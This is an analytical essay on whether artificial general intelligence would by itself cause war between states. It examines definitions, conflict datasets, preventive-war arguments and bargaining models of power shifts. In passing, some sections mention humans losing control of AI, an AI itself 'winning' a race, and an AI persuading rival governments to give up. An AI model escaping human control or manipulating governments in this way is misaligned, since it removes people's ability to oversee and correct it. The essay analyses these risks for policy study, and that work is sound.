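# Would artificial general intelligence by itself start a war between states?

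## What does the claim mean by AGI, by war and by "by itself"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies are openly trying to build it. Most of them are in the United States, and Chinese developers are some way behind. Some writers on international security think AGI would shift the balance of power so sharply that the leading country's rivals would rather fight than accept the result. The strongest form of the claim is that creating AGI would by itself start a war between states. This claim is about decisions made by governments, not about whether AI systems might seize weapons and start a war of their own.

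How believable the claim is depends a good deal on what its words mean, and authors do not use them alike.

### Artificial general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, covering ten broad abilities with equal weight, and count a score of 100% as AGI. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 57%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use a stricter definition, under which AGI performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

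Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, says AGI must outdo people at a broad range of important tasks and, "crucially", must also be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help. He gives this definition in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

That addition matters because a machine with only the abilities of a well-educated adult could be a very useful worker without changing the military balance. According to Mueller, self-improvement is why enthusiasts expect explosive economic growth and transformed armed forces soon after AGI arrives. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses a human-level definition and warns that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would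 first have to put it to use. An author who sets a low threshold therefore needs to explain how AGI would lead to power, a step that Mueller's definition already largely includes.

A low threshold also means that AGI may already exist. Rendall and colleagues cite a few writers who think it does, and no state has gone to war over it. If those writers are right, the strongest form of the claim is already false for human-level AGI, and its defenders must mean a more capable system.

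When people mean something stronger than AGI, they usually mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence through what researchers call an intelligence explosion, rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. AI systems already write much of the code used to build new ones. If each generation does this work better than the last, it helps produce a more capable successor, and progress speeds up. This feedback can involve software alone, or also the design of chips and the factories that make them.

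Nobody knows how fast such a loop would run. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The speed matters to the claim about war because a slow rise gives rivals time to catch up or adapt, while a fast one may leave them little time to do anything except attack or accept it.

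### War between states

Political scientists usually call a conflict a war once it has caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. For an inter-state war, the Correlates of War project also requires sustained combat between regular armed forces on both sides, and it counts only the deaths of military personnel (Sarkees, *The COW Typology of War*). A massacre of prisoners would therefore not count as a war, however many people it killed.

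The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden uses the same threshold but counts deaths differently. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) classifies a conflict with 25 to 999 battle-related deaths in a calendar year as minor, and UCDP records no armed conflict below 25. Under the *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026), civilians killed in the bombardment of cities or bases count, but those killed in attacks aimed only at civilians do not.

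Most of the attacks that people discuss in connection with AGI fall below these thresholds. Sabotage, meaning covert or limited damage to a rival's AI project, might ruin months of work and kill nobody, as might a cyberattack that shuts down a data centre's cooling. A single missile strike on that data centre might kill a dozen people, too few for UCDP to record any conflict. If the missiles also hit a nearby barracks and killed three hundred soldiers, the exchange could count as a minor conflict. The Correlates of War project would not count even two thousand dead soldiers as an inter-state war if the attacked state never fought back. Assassinating civilian AI researchers would not add to either project's count of battle deaths.

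UCDP also requires the two sides to state incompatible positions about government or territory. Two countries that fired missiles at each other purely over who may build AGI would not clearly qualify, whatever the death toll, so the dataset might miss the event that the claim predicts. It makes sense to keep the threshold of 1,000 deaths and the requirement that both sides fight, but to drop any condition on what the dispute is about.

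Such choices affect how recent conflicts are counted and labelled. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. It called the fighting between Iran and Israel a war, and the fighting between India and Pakistan a conflict. *Global trends in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counted six conflicts between states in the same year.

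Writers on AGI often predict something broader than war. Mueller analyses "preventive attack", which he defines to include cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations, coercive threats and missile strikes. This broad definition suits his purpose of working out how to deter all of them. But evidence that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project is not yet evidence that it would go to war, although sabotage could lead to war.

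### Why a state might strike first

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to do worse if it fights a stronger rival later. Some historians see Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 as preventive, because its generals expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917 and thought their own chances were shrinking. A state starts a preemptive war because it thinks an enemy is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai. An attack on a rival's unfinished AGI would nearly always be preventive, since the attacker fears what the rival will be able to do in a year or two. The rival's promises of good behaviour may not help because of what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a state that becomes much stronger may no longer have a reason to keep its promises.

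States can also frighten each other without meaning to. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. For example, a country might train an AI to find the holes in its own computer networks. The same system can find the holes in a neighbour's, so the neighbour has to guess what it is for. Kreps, who takes the idea of the security dilemma from the political scientist Robert Jervis, thinks AI makes this guessing harder than nuclear weapons did, because an outsider can count missiles but cannot easily see what a private company's software can do.

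Nuclear weapons are the main reason great powers have been wary of attacking one another. They deter attack because enough of a state's nuclear forces would survive for it to retaliate, which is called second-strike capability. A missile submarine deep in the ocean, for example, can still fire after an enemy has destroyed every base at home. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate such submarines or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Others think countermeasures would prevent this.

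If AI could do this, its owner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, whatever they do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers across every form of power and stay in that position indefinitely. A state that could disarm all its nuclear rivals without suffering unacceptable retaliation, and then stop them from rearming, would qualify. The United States of 1945 to 1949 would not, because even as the only state with atomic bombs, it could not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could ever provide such an advantage, but they add that foreign governments may fear it anyway.

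### Four readings of the claim

Authors differ widely over how closely AGI and war are connected. Patell and Guest place the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the estimates for preventive conflict, and the RAND analyst Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. The question covers four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Taken literally, "AGI would start a war" means that AGI makes war certain. If AGI arrived and no war followed, the claim would be false. A convincing account of how two rivals could get through the transition peacefully would be nearly as strong a refutation, because a certain outcome has no exceptions. No evidence available before AGI arrives could prove the claim.

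A more reasonable version of the claim is that AGI makes war more likely than not. There is no record of countries acquiring AGI from which to count the wars that followed, so estimates have to rely on theory, war games and older cases that partly resemble this one. Wars between states are also rare. 2025 was a record year, with eight interstate conflicts in a world of nearly two hundred states, and some of those were too small to be wars. AGI would have to raise the odds of war between any particular pair of countries a long way to bring them above one half. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. That is an informed judgement by people who study the causes of war, rather than a measurement, and a higher estimate would also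 rest on judgement.

The third reading is that AGI makes war more likely than it would otherwise be. CNAS takes this position when it warns that the race and the technology could make military conflict more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two powers had a 4% chance of war over the next ten years without AGI and an 8% chance with it. AGI would double the risk, but peace would still be much more likely than war. Neither a peaceful decade nor a war would settle whether this reading is correct.

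Even the modest claim that AGI raises the risk of war can't be assumed, because AGI might also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues list several ways it could do so, including growth that eases scarcity, better monitoring of arms control agreements, fewer misjudgements by leaders, and perhaps new ways to make promises binding. Kreps goes further and argues that the dangerous time is the period of uncertainty before AGI, which a faster and more open race would shorten. To establish that AGI raises the risk, one would have to show that the paths to war outweigh the effects that reduce it, not just that such paths exist.

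A final view is that AGI leads to war only if leaders believe in its power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that if states think AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage, they have an incentive to fight to keep it out of their adversaries' hands. Mueller likewise holds that what decision-makers expect of AGI matters more for stability than how close it is or what it would actually do. So a mistaken belief could start a war, and a real advantage might not if no government took it seriously. Belief would not be enough, though, since on Mueller's account the AI race leads to more conflict only if leaders acquire a motive to use force and deterrence fails.

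This reading is the easiest to investigate now, because leaders speak, spend and plan before AGI exists. President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that he thinks the stakes are high, but it is very little evidence of whether he would bomb a nuclear-armed country over them. The word "only" can also be challenged. Rendall and colleagues point out that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that this could lead to a war even if no leader had ever believed in decisive advantages.

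### "By itself"

In the strict sense, AGI would start a war by itself if it were a sufficient cause, meaning that it was enough to make states with no other quarrel fight. France would then have reason to attack Britain if Britain built AGI first. The literature on AGI and war is overwhelmingly about the United States and China, which suggests that most authors assume an existing rivalry without saying so. They also tend to assume the present path, on which a few competing firms in rival states build AGI with no binding international agreement. A cause that leads to war only under these conditions is not sufficient in the strict sense.

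"Trigger" is often the more accurate word. The assassination at Sarajevo set off the First World War, but few people think it would have done so in a Europe without hostile alliances. The dispute over Taiwan could play the same role as those alliances. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chances that a crisis there leads to war. Without the dispute over Taiwan's status, an AI race would be much less likely to start a war in this way.

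AGI might also be just one pressure among several, adding to mistrust, trade disputes and an arms race without being decisive. The fighting in such a war could easily reach AI facilities. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector to coerce or weaken it. Such attacks would not show that AGI had caused the war. The test is whether the war would have happened without AGI, which is hard to settle for any single war. Historians still disagree about what caused the war that began in 1914.

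The same test has to allow for a war that starts before AGI exists. If a state fights to stop a rival from building AGI, the cause is the expectation of AGI, and if that state wins, AGI may never be built. War might also come later, if a state that has AGI tries to remain the only one. Burdette and Demelash think an attempt to preserve such a monopoly is relatively more likely to lead to war than an attempt to prevent a monopoly.

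## How does the argument get from AGI to war?

People predicted wars over intelligent machines long before anyone knew how to build them. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis imagined a war late this century between people who want to create godlike machines and people who would kill to prevent it, with billions of deaths. The two camps cut across national borders, so this would be closer to a global civil war than to a war between states.

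The version about states became well known in September 2017, when Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A few days later, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that national competition for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. According to *AI geopolitics*, an article from the Italian business school SDA Bocconi, Putin's line sounded for years like the usual rhetoric about a technology race.

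Neither man explained why a government that feared losing the race would start a war it might not survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already gone further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues still cite it for the idea that a visible intelligence explosion in one country could push another to risk war. The more detailed arguments date from 2023 onwards and come mostly from people who want to stop, slow or regulate the race to AGI. That gives them a reason to stress the dangers of the race, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

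### Four ways a race could end

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gives one of the fullest versions. Aguirre (2025), in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, asks readers to picture a company, perhaps working with its government, that is clearly on the threshold of AI that rapidly improves itself. (The text is chapter 7 of *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long essay that Aguirre has since revised.) Companies are already racing one another, advisers to the US Congress have recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and the United States restricts exports of its best AI chips. Aguirre thinks such a race can end in only four ways:

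- An agreement or an outside force stops it.
- One party builds powerful AGI first and then stops everyone else.
- The racers destroy one another's capacity to continue.
- Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He doubts that the racers would agree to stop. A government could halt the companies on its own territory, but a halt across countries would take unprecedented coordination, and each side would object that the other would rush ahead. He thinks the racers might stop only if they came to see the race as suicidal. He says this happened near the end of the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders realised that a nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker whose victim never fired back.

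Aguirre argues that building AGI first would not be enough for one side to win, because rivals left alone would build it too and the lead would disappear. The winner would have to stop them. He considers four ways to do this: overwhelming weapons, cyberattacks, an AI persuasive enough to talk the rivals into giving up, and enough wealth to buy them out. He dismisses all four briefly in footnotes. He says that weapons would mean war and that cyberattacks would lead to escalation and then war. He calls persuasion "magical thinking" and answers the buyout with a joke about selling bridges.

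This step gives rivals a reason to fear even a leader who means them no harm. They can work out that the leader must shut down their programmes to stay ahead, so the race will end with them losing power unless they act. Aguirre expects them to be "highly motivated" to obtain the capability or destroy it, by force or by stealth. They would prefer to obtain it. The attacks might begin with sabotage of chip factories or of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. But he thinks they could end only when every party had lost the ability either to race or to attack. Because all would believe their survival was at stake, he expects that to mean a catastrophic war.

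Aguirre argues that handing AGI to a responsible institution would not help, because no existing institution could develop it without inviting immediate attack. Other governments would reason that an AGI outside its makers' control endangered everybody, and that one under control endangered any adversary that was behind. He accepts that countries could set up an international body to do the work, but he sees no sign of one.

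That dilemma is a good reason to expect every rival to be alarmed, but a weaker reason to expect them to attack. Aguirre goes from "highly motivated" governments to a likely catastrophic war within a few sentences, and he says almost nothing about the consequences of attacking a state with nuclear weapons. A government can badly want to destroy something and still leave it alone. His account also leaves out that attacks can stop because the attacker gives up or wins a concession. He writes that a situation in which several hostile powers each control a superintelligence "looks like war again", but the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile and extremely well armed for four decades and never went to war with each other.

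His conclusion also gets stronger as the chapter goes on. He first warns that a world war may well result, then says that the probability of one radically increases. By the end of the argument, he allows only two outcomes, catastrophic conflict or victory for the AI itself. His reasons support the earlier wording much better than the later wording.

### An AGI that does what its makers want

Much work on AI safety is about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that solving alignment would not remove the reason to attack. The essay appeared shortly after *Time* published an article in which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of bombing data centres to stop dangerous AI.

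The argument starts from the claim that building AGI exposes everyone to some risk of extinction, as part of a bet they never agreed to, and that most people would already regard this as aggression. The writer compares it to drugging a short-sighted stranger in an alley and correcting their eyesight. Even if the operation succeeded, the stranger would have every right to be angry.

Even a perfectly aligned AGI would be aligned with somebody, perhaps an authoritarian state, a company interested mainly in profit, an ideologue, or a kind person with blind spots. Its power would spread that party's values at the expense of everyone else's. People have often been ready to die for their religions, nations and ways of life, so some states might strike first even if they were sure that the AGI would do exactly what its makers wanted.

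The writer imagines someone about to switch on an aligned AGI. All eight billion people in the world file past, hear what will happen, and get a gun and a promise that they can shoot the person without consequences. The writer guesses that the person would be dead before the hundredth visitor. That may be right, but it depends on the promise, and a state that bombed American or Chinese data centres could expect very serious consequences. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that many people would want to stop AGI, but it doesn't show how many would try if they expected to suffer for it. The essay itself concludes only that data centres "might" get bombed.

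The argument separates the motive for an attack from the question of whether the AI is safe. Foreign governments may fear what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which the United States would use an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to undermine their countries' survival. Better alignment would not calm that fear and could make it worse, since an AI that reliably follows orders is a more useful weapon.

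One reader commenting on the essay objected that its basic argument would apply equally to industrialisation. The reader thought that if one company built an AGI that served only the company, a competitor could sell one that did whatever the customer wanted, and customers would buy that instead. In such a market, no single set of values would win. The objection holds if AGI spreads at the speed of an ordinary product, but not if the first owner gets so far ahead that no competitor ever reaches the market.

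### From competition to crisis

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, bases his argument on competition in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He says the argument does not depend on the concepts of AGI or superintelligence, although he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He worries that racing makes everyone careless, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. He thinks armed forces will come under similar pressure because the disadvantage of being more cautious than other countries will become intolerable.

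Brundage describes two ways AGI could lead to fighting between states. One is a "flash war", which he compares to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Automated military systems on two sides would react to each other and do serious damage before any commander understood what was happening. This could happen without anyone deciding to start a war or believing that AGI brings dominance.

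The other is a deliberate attack on a country that seems close to gaining an intolerable capability, such as a way to neutralise the attacker's nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though by the usual definitions it is preventive. He thinks the Cold War offers limited reassurance, because the superpowers needed a long time to work out mutual deterrence and build diplomatic and military contacts, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. Under that pressure, even a government with incomplete information could feel an overwhelming need to strike first.

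However, Brundage calls crises likely, and war is one of the forms they could take. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a war and, as he points out, led the superpowers to set up a hotline. His chapter gives good reasons to think that fast AI progress between rivals raises the risk of war. It gives less support to the idea that AGI would start one by itself, because he identifies unrestrained competition as the cause, and the same technology would be less dangerous without that competition.

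Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025) make a more deterministic forecast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They extrapolate from the present race, assuming that no international arrangement prevents dangerous AI. They argue that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, every strategically important capability will depend on a single factor, how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. Since the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's margin can only grow. In their forecast, superpowers that understand this will put the full resources of the state into a race to superintelligence. The race ends with one of them dominating the world, humans losing control of the AI, or an attack by a country that is falling behind.

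The outcome depends largely on what the laggards can see. If progress is easy to predict, or if the leader fails to hide its programme, the laggards will at some point realise that they are going to lose while they still have one last chance to prevent it. Amadori and colleagues think the laggards would then probably attack, starting a highly destructive war between superpowers. Smaller countries could neither win the race nor stop it. Their best option might be what the paper calls a "Vassal's Wager", which means joining one superpower and hoping that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war and treats its allies decently afterwards.

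This version is unusually clear about its conditions. War is one of three endings, and a leading country that hid its progress well enough might avoid it. But the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that access to the best AI outweighs everything else. Chips, power stations, factories and existing nuclear arsenals might still matter a great deal, and then a country with weaker AI could have better options than a desperate attack. Amadori and colleagues say that outcomes become much harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research.

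### The argument in five premises

Apart from the flash war, these accounts all describe a preventive attack. For that to be a sensible decision, five things have to be true:

1. AGI gives its owner power that rivals cannot resist.
2. Rivals see this in time to act.
3. The owner cannot credibly promise restraint.
4. Force can stop the project at a cost the attacker can bear.
5. No cheaper way out exists.

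A mistaken belief can take the place of any of these facts, but the attacker has to believe all five at once.

Suppose first that rivals could resist the power AGI brings. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily. They think the first state to have AGI would gain a decisive advantage only if AI brought a sudden leap in military power and could defeat nuclear deterrents. Without such a leap, rivals would have reason to invest in AI and copy the leader, but little reason to attack.

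AGI might also give a state real power that its rivals don't notice. A government that dismissed AGI as hype, or never learned how far a secret project had got, would lose without fighting. Opinions about AI differ widely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that only some actors will treat its development as a winner-take-all game in which coming second means "utter strategic subordination".

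A believable promise would also remove the motive for war. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that countries could accept another country's superintelligence if its owner could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, and that they would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage can, by definition, ignore anyone who tries to hold it to a treaty. Public statements can add to rivals' fears. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think this gives Russia and China clear reason to worry.

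Force also has to be worth using. An attack that delayed the project by a month would achieve little, and one that brought nuclear retaliation could be as bad for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman accept that retaliation could be that bad, but reply that a rival might expect a limited strike to stay limited, whether it used cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons.

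Finally, a rival would not go to war if it had a less damaging option. It could try to catch up, negotiate, disrupt the project covertly, or steal the AI. Aguirre partly undermines his own argument by saying that rivals would rather obtain AGI than destroy it, and that private companies would find it very hard to keep a powerful state from stealing their models. If he is right, theft would harm the rival far less than war would. But theft might not be enough, because, as Brundage notes, a country also needs the computing power to run what it has stolen, so a state with good spies but few chips could still see no good alternative to war.

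Katzke and Futerman use much the same reasoning against people who want the United States to race. They argue that anyone who wants America to reach superintelligence first, because the first owner will dominate, must accept that China can reason the same way. They conclude that racing carries a significant risk of great-power war unless rivals don't understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or rivals believe they can win. They think the project's size makes secrecy very unlikely. The third exception implies that a close race is in one respect safer than a lopsided one, since a country that expects to win has no need to attack.

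The argument requires all five premises to be true, so it is weaker than it looks when each one seems plausible. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Each premise would need a chance of about 87% for all five to be more likely than not to be true.

In practice, two of the premises conflict, because the sudden leap that would make the owner's power hardest to resist would also give rivals the least time to notice it. The argument is strongest when progress is fast enough to leave rivals behind but predictable enough for them to see it coming. Amadori and colleagues expect an attack in that situation.

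It is also unclear whether the premises describe AGI or something more advanced. Aguirre's chapter is about AGI, but his argument about war begins with AI that is on the verge of rapid self-improvement. Elsewhere he allows that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable. He then argues that competition and self-improvement would probably lead from there to superintelligence, though he adds that this is not a law of nature. Katzke and Futerman explicitly chose to write about superintelligence because the case for a decisive advantage is clearest there. They note that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by leading in its development.

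The LessWrong essay is an exception, because it argues that human-level AGI might be enough to provoke an attack. A country that had it could command an immense amount of mental labour, field an almost entirely robotic army, and perhaps shield itself from a nuclear strike. But the essay spends only a few sentences on this, and a robot army would also need factories and time. The argument that superintelligence would provoke an attack therefore extends to AGI only if superintelligence follows soon after, or if rivals expect it to and attack early.

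The step from wanting to attack to attacking is also easy to miss. It appears in the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects. In Delaney's summary of that case in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore forcibly prevent it. It is enough to explain the fear that superintelligence would give irresistible power, that rivals would have timely warning and that promises would be worthless. Whether a state uses force depends on what force would achieve, what the state would lose by using it and what else it could do. Aguirre and the LessWrong writer say much less about these questions.

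Even an attack need not become a war, which is a problem for the argument. An attacker may be able to bear the consequences of a strike that stays limited, but such a strike is not a war. Few governments would find the consequences bearable if a strike were sure to bring full-scale war with a nuclear power. War is therefore most likely if the attacker wrongly expects a mild response, or if it would rather fight a terrible war than live permanently at a rival's mercy. Rendall and colleagues take the second possibility seriously because the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. But they also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

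## When does a coming shift in power make war rational?

The argument that AGI would lead to war assumes that a state with AGI could not credibly promise restraint. Political scientists have studied such promises for decades, mostly with simple mathematical models in which two states divide something they both want. Few of these models are about AI, but they help identify when a promise is no longer enough to prevent war.

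### Why rational states should avoid war

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money. If two states could foresee the result, both would do better by agreeing to it instead of fighting. Wars still happen, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war.

In his example, two players can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can start a war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. This range of possible deals exists because war is costly, and it widens as the cost of war rises.

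By this standard, many explanations of war are incomplete, including some about AGI. Two sides could share the benefits of AGI without a fight, so neither its value nor the lack of a world government to punish an attacker is enough to explain a war. Fearon raises the same objection to the usual argument for preventive war. A rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has a strong reason to offer its worried rival a generous deal.

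He thinks rational states fail to reach a deal for two main reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. If both players in the example felt sure of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well its army would fight, but it could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan. A government whose AI could break into its rivals' military networks would have the same difficulty, because demonstrating this would show the rivals which security flaws to fix.

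Delaney expects AI to make a state's strength harder to judge because outsiders can't easily see what software can do, a point Kreps also makes. Judging it will be harder still if companies keep their best models to themselves, although spies in the leading project could provide some of the missing information. Nobody has fought a war with AGI, so two governments could look at the same evidence and honestly disagree about who would win.

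The other reason is the commitment problem. Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be split, such as a throne, but he thinks states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. World dominance might seem to be such a prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that both sides would still prefer drawing lots, with the same odds of winning, to fighting a war. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

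### How a shift in power defeats the bargain

Suppose one state is getting stronger. It can offer its rival generous terms today, but both sides know that once it is stronger it will want better terms and the rival will have to accept them. Fearon shows that if the rival's expected decline is large enough compared with the harm it would suffer in a war, even getting everything today will not make up for what it stands to lose later. The rival then does better by fighting while it still has a good chance of winning.

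This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misinformed. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, so it does not even have to expect an attack. In Fearon's example, the United States went to war over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from gaining the bargaining power that would come with control of so much oil, not because it expected Iraq to invade America. China could likewise have a reason to stop an American AGI, without believing that America would ever attack, if it expected to have to give way on Taiwan, trade and all their other disputes.

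Powell found that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Rational states fight when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is roughly what the two sides would save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. A state that loses a little power each year may accept a concession each year, but a state that will lose the same amount overnight may find no concession big enough.

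When both states in this model care a great deal about the future, a preventive war that would destroy a fifth of the prize they are fighting over is rational only if the rising state's chance of winning is about to go up by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift in power can justify it, because the chance would have to rise by more than 100 points. This result depends on assuming that nothing worse can happen to a state than losing the whole prize.

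Powell also describes a way for war to become rational without any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state might prefer fighting one war to paying that cost indefinitely. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying far enough ahead might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He didn't start that war. But an AI race that took a growing share of national income every year, with no end in sight, could put governments under similar pressure.

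### A worked example

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. Both have a discount factor of d = 0.9, so next period's prize counts for 90% as much as this period's. The declining state would win a war with probability p = 0.5 now but only q later, and a war reduces its payoff by c per period. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on.

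Averaged over all periods, fighting now is worth p − c to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize in the current period, which is 1 − d, or a tenth, of the total value. After that, its stronger rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting at the new odds, q − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most (1 − d) + d × max(q − c, 0).

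| Cost of war (c) | Later chance of winning (q) | Value of subordination | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Wait |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Fight |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Fight |

When war does little damage and the decline is small, the declining state waits only if its rival concedes at least 85% of the prize in the current period. Countries that are ahead in a technological race don't usually offer that much. When war does little damage and the decline is steep, no offer is good enough and the state fights.

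If c rises to 0.45, fighting is worth only 0.05. Waiting is worth up to 0.10 even if the state gets nothing afterwards, so it waits however far its chances fall. But this assumes that getting nothing is the worst outcome. A government might consider permanent subordination to a rival, perhaps with a foreign power choosing its leaders, worse than getting nothing. If subordination is worth −0.10 per period, waiting is worth only 0.01, so the state fights.

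The answer therefore depends on the size of the shift, the damage the war would do and how bad subordination would be. For nuclear-armed states, the last two matter at least as much as the size of the shift, which is the focus of most arguments that AGI leads to war. Suppose the war would do damage worth 2 per period, twice the value of the whole prize. Fighting would then be worth −1.5, and the state would choose it only if it valued subordination at less than about −1.8, which means its leaders would have to think that living under their rival was worse than a nuclear war.

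The example puts the declining state in a weak bargaining position because the stronger rival makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and keeps everything the two states save by avoiding war. In Powell's model the declining state makes the offers, so the shift in power must be larger before war makes sense. Nobody knows which assumption would fit an AI race better.

The state's present strength matters too. If its chance of winning now were only 15%, with c at 0.10, fighting would be worth 0.05, and it would have too little to lose from the shift to go to war. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* similarly argues that if the leading country had a fast intelligence explosion, the weaker country could not realistically attack. If the weaker country were about to succeed first, the leading country would hold back for fear of nuclear retaliation. The essay concludes that an AGI under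 its makers' control would not greatly raise the chance of conflict. Its claim that the weaker country could not attack is less convincing than its claim about retaliation, because a country may be able to destroy a few data centres even if it could never win a war.

A state that already has AGI might have the strongest motive to fight. Suppose c is 0.10 and the state has a 95% chance of winning a war now, but only a 50% chance once its rival also has AGI. Fighting now would be worth 0.85, and waiting would be worth at most 0.46. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

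### When a rival's programme is hidden

Governments would not know q. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and sees a strong self-interested case for attacking it first. One reader who had investigated the question put that chance below 10%, mainly because reliably disarming a nuclear power would be so hard.

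In the worked example, this disagreement could determine whether the declining state goes to war. Suppose the rival's project will either reduce that state to nothing or leave its chances unchanged. With c at 0.10, fighting is the better choice if the first outcome has a probability of more than about one in six. A government that shared Delaney's view would attack, while one that shared the reader's view would be willing to take a deal. With c at 0.30, the threshold would rise to about 44%. At 0.40 or above, an attack would not be justified even if the first outcome were certain, as long as subordination was no worse than nothing.

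A government also has to guess how far its rival has got. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in military strength rather than from ordinary economic growth. A state can decide not to invest, and if its rivals could see every investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war would deter it and there would be peace. War becomes possible when a state can hope to finish in secret, before its rivals can stop it. Because its rivals know it is tempted to do this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

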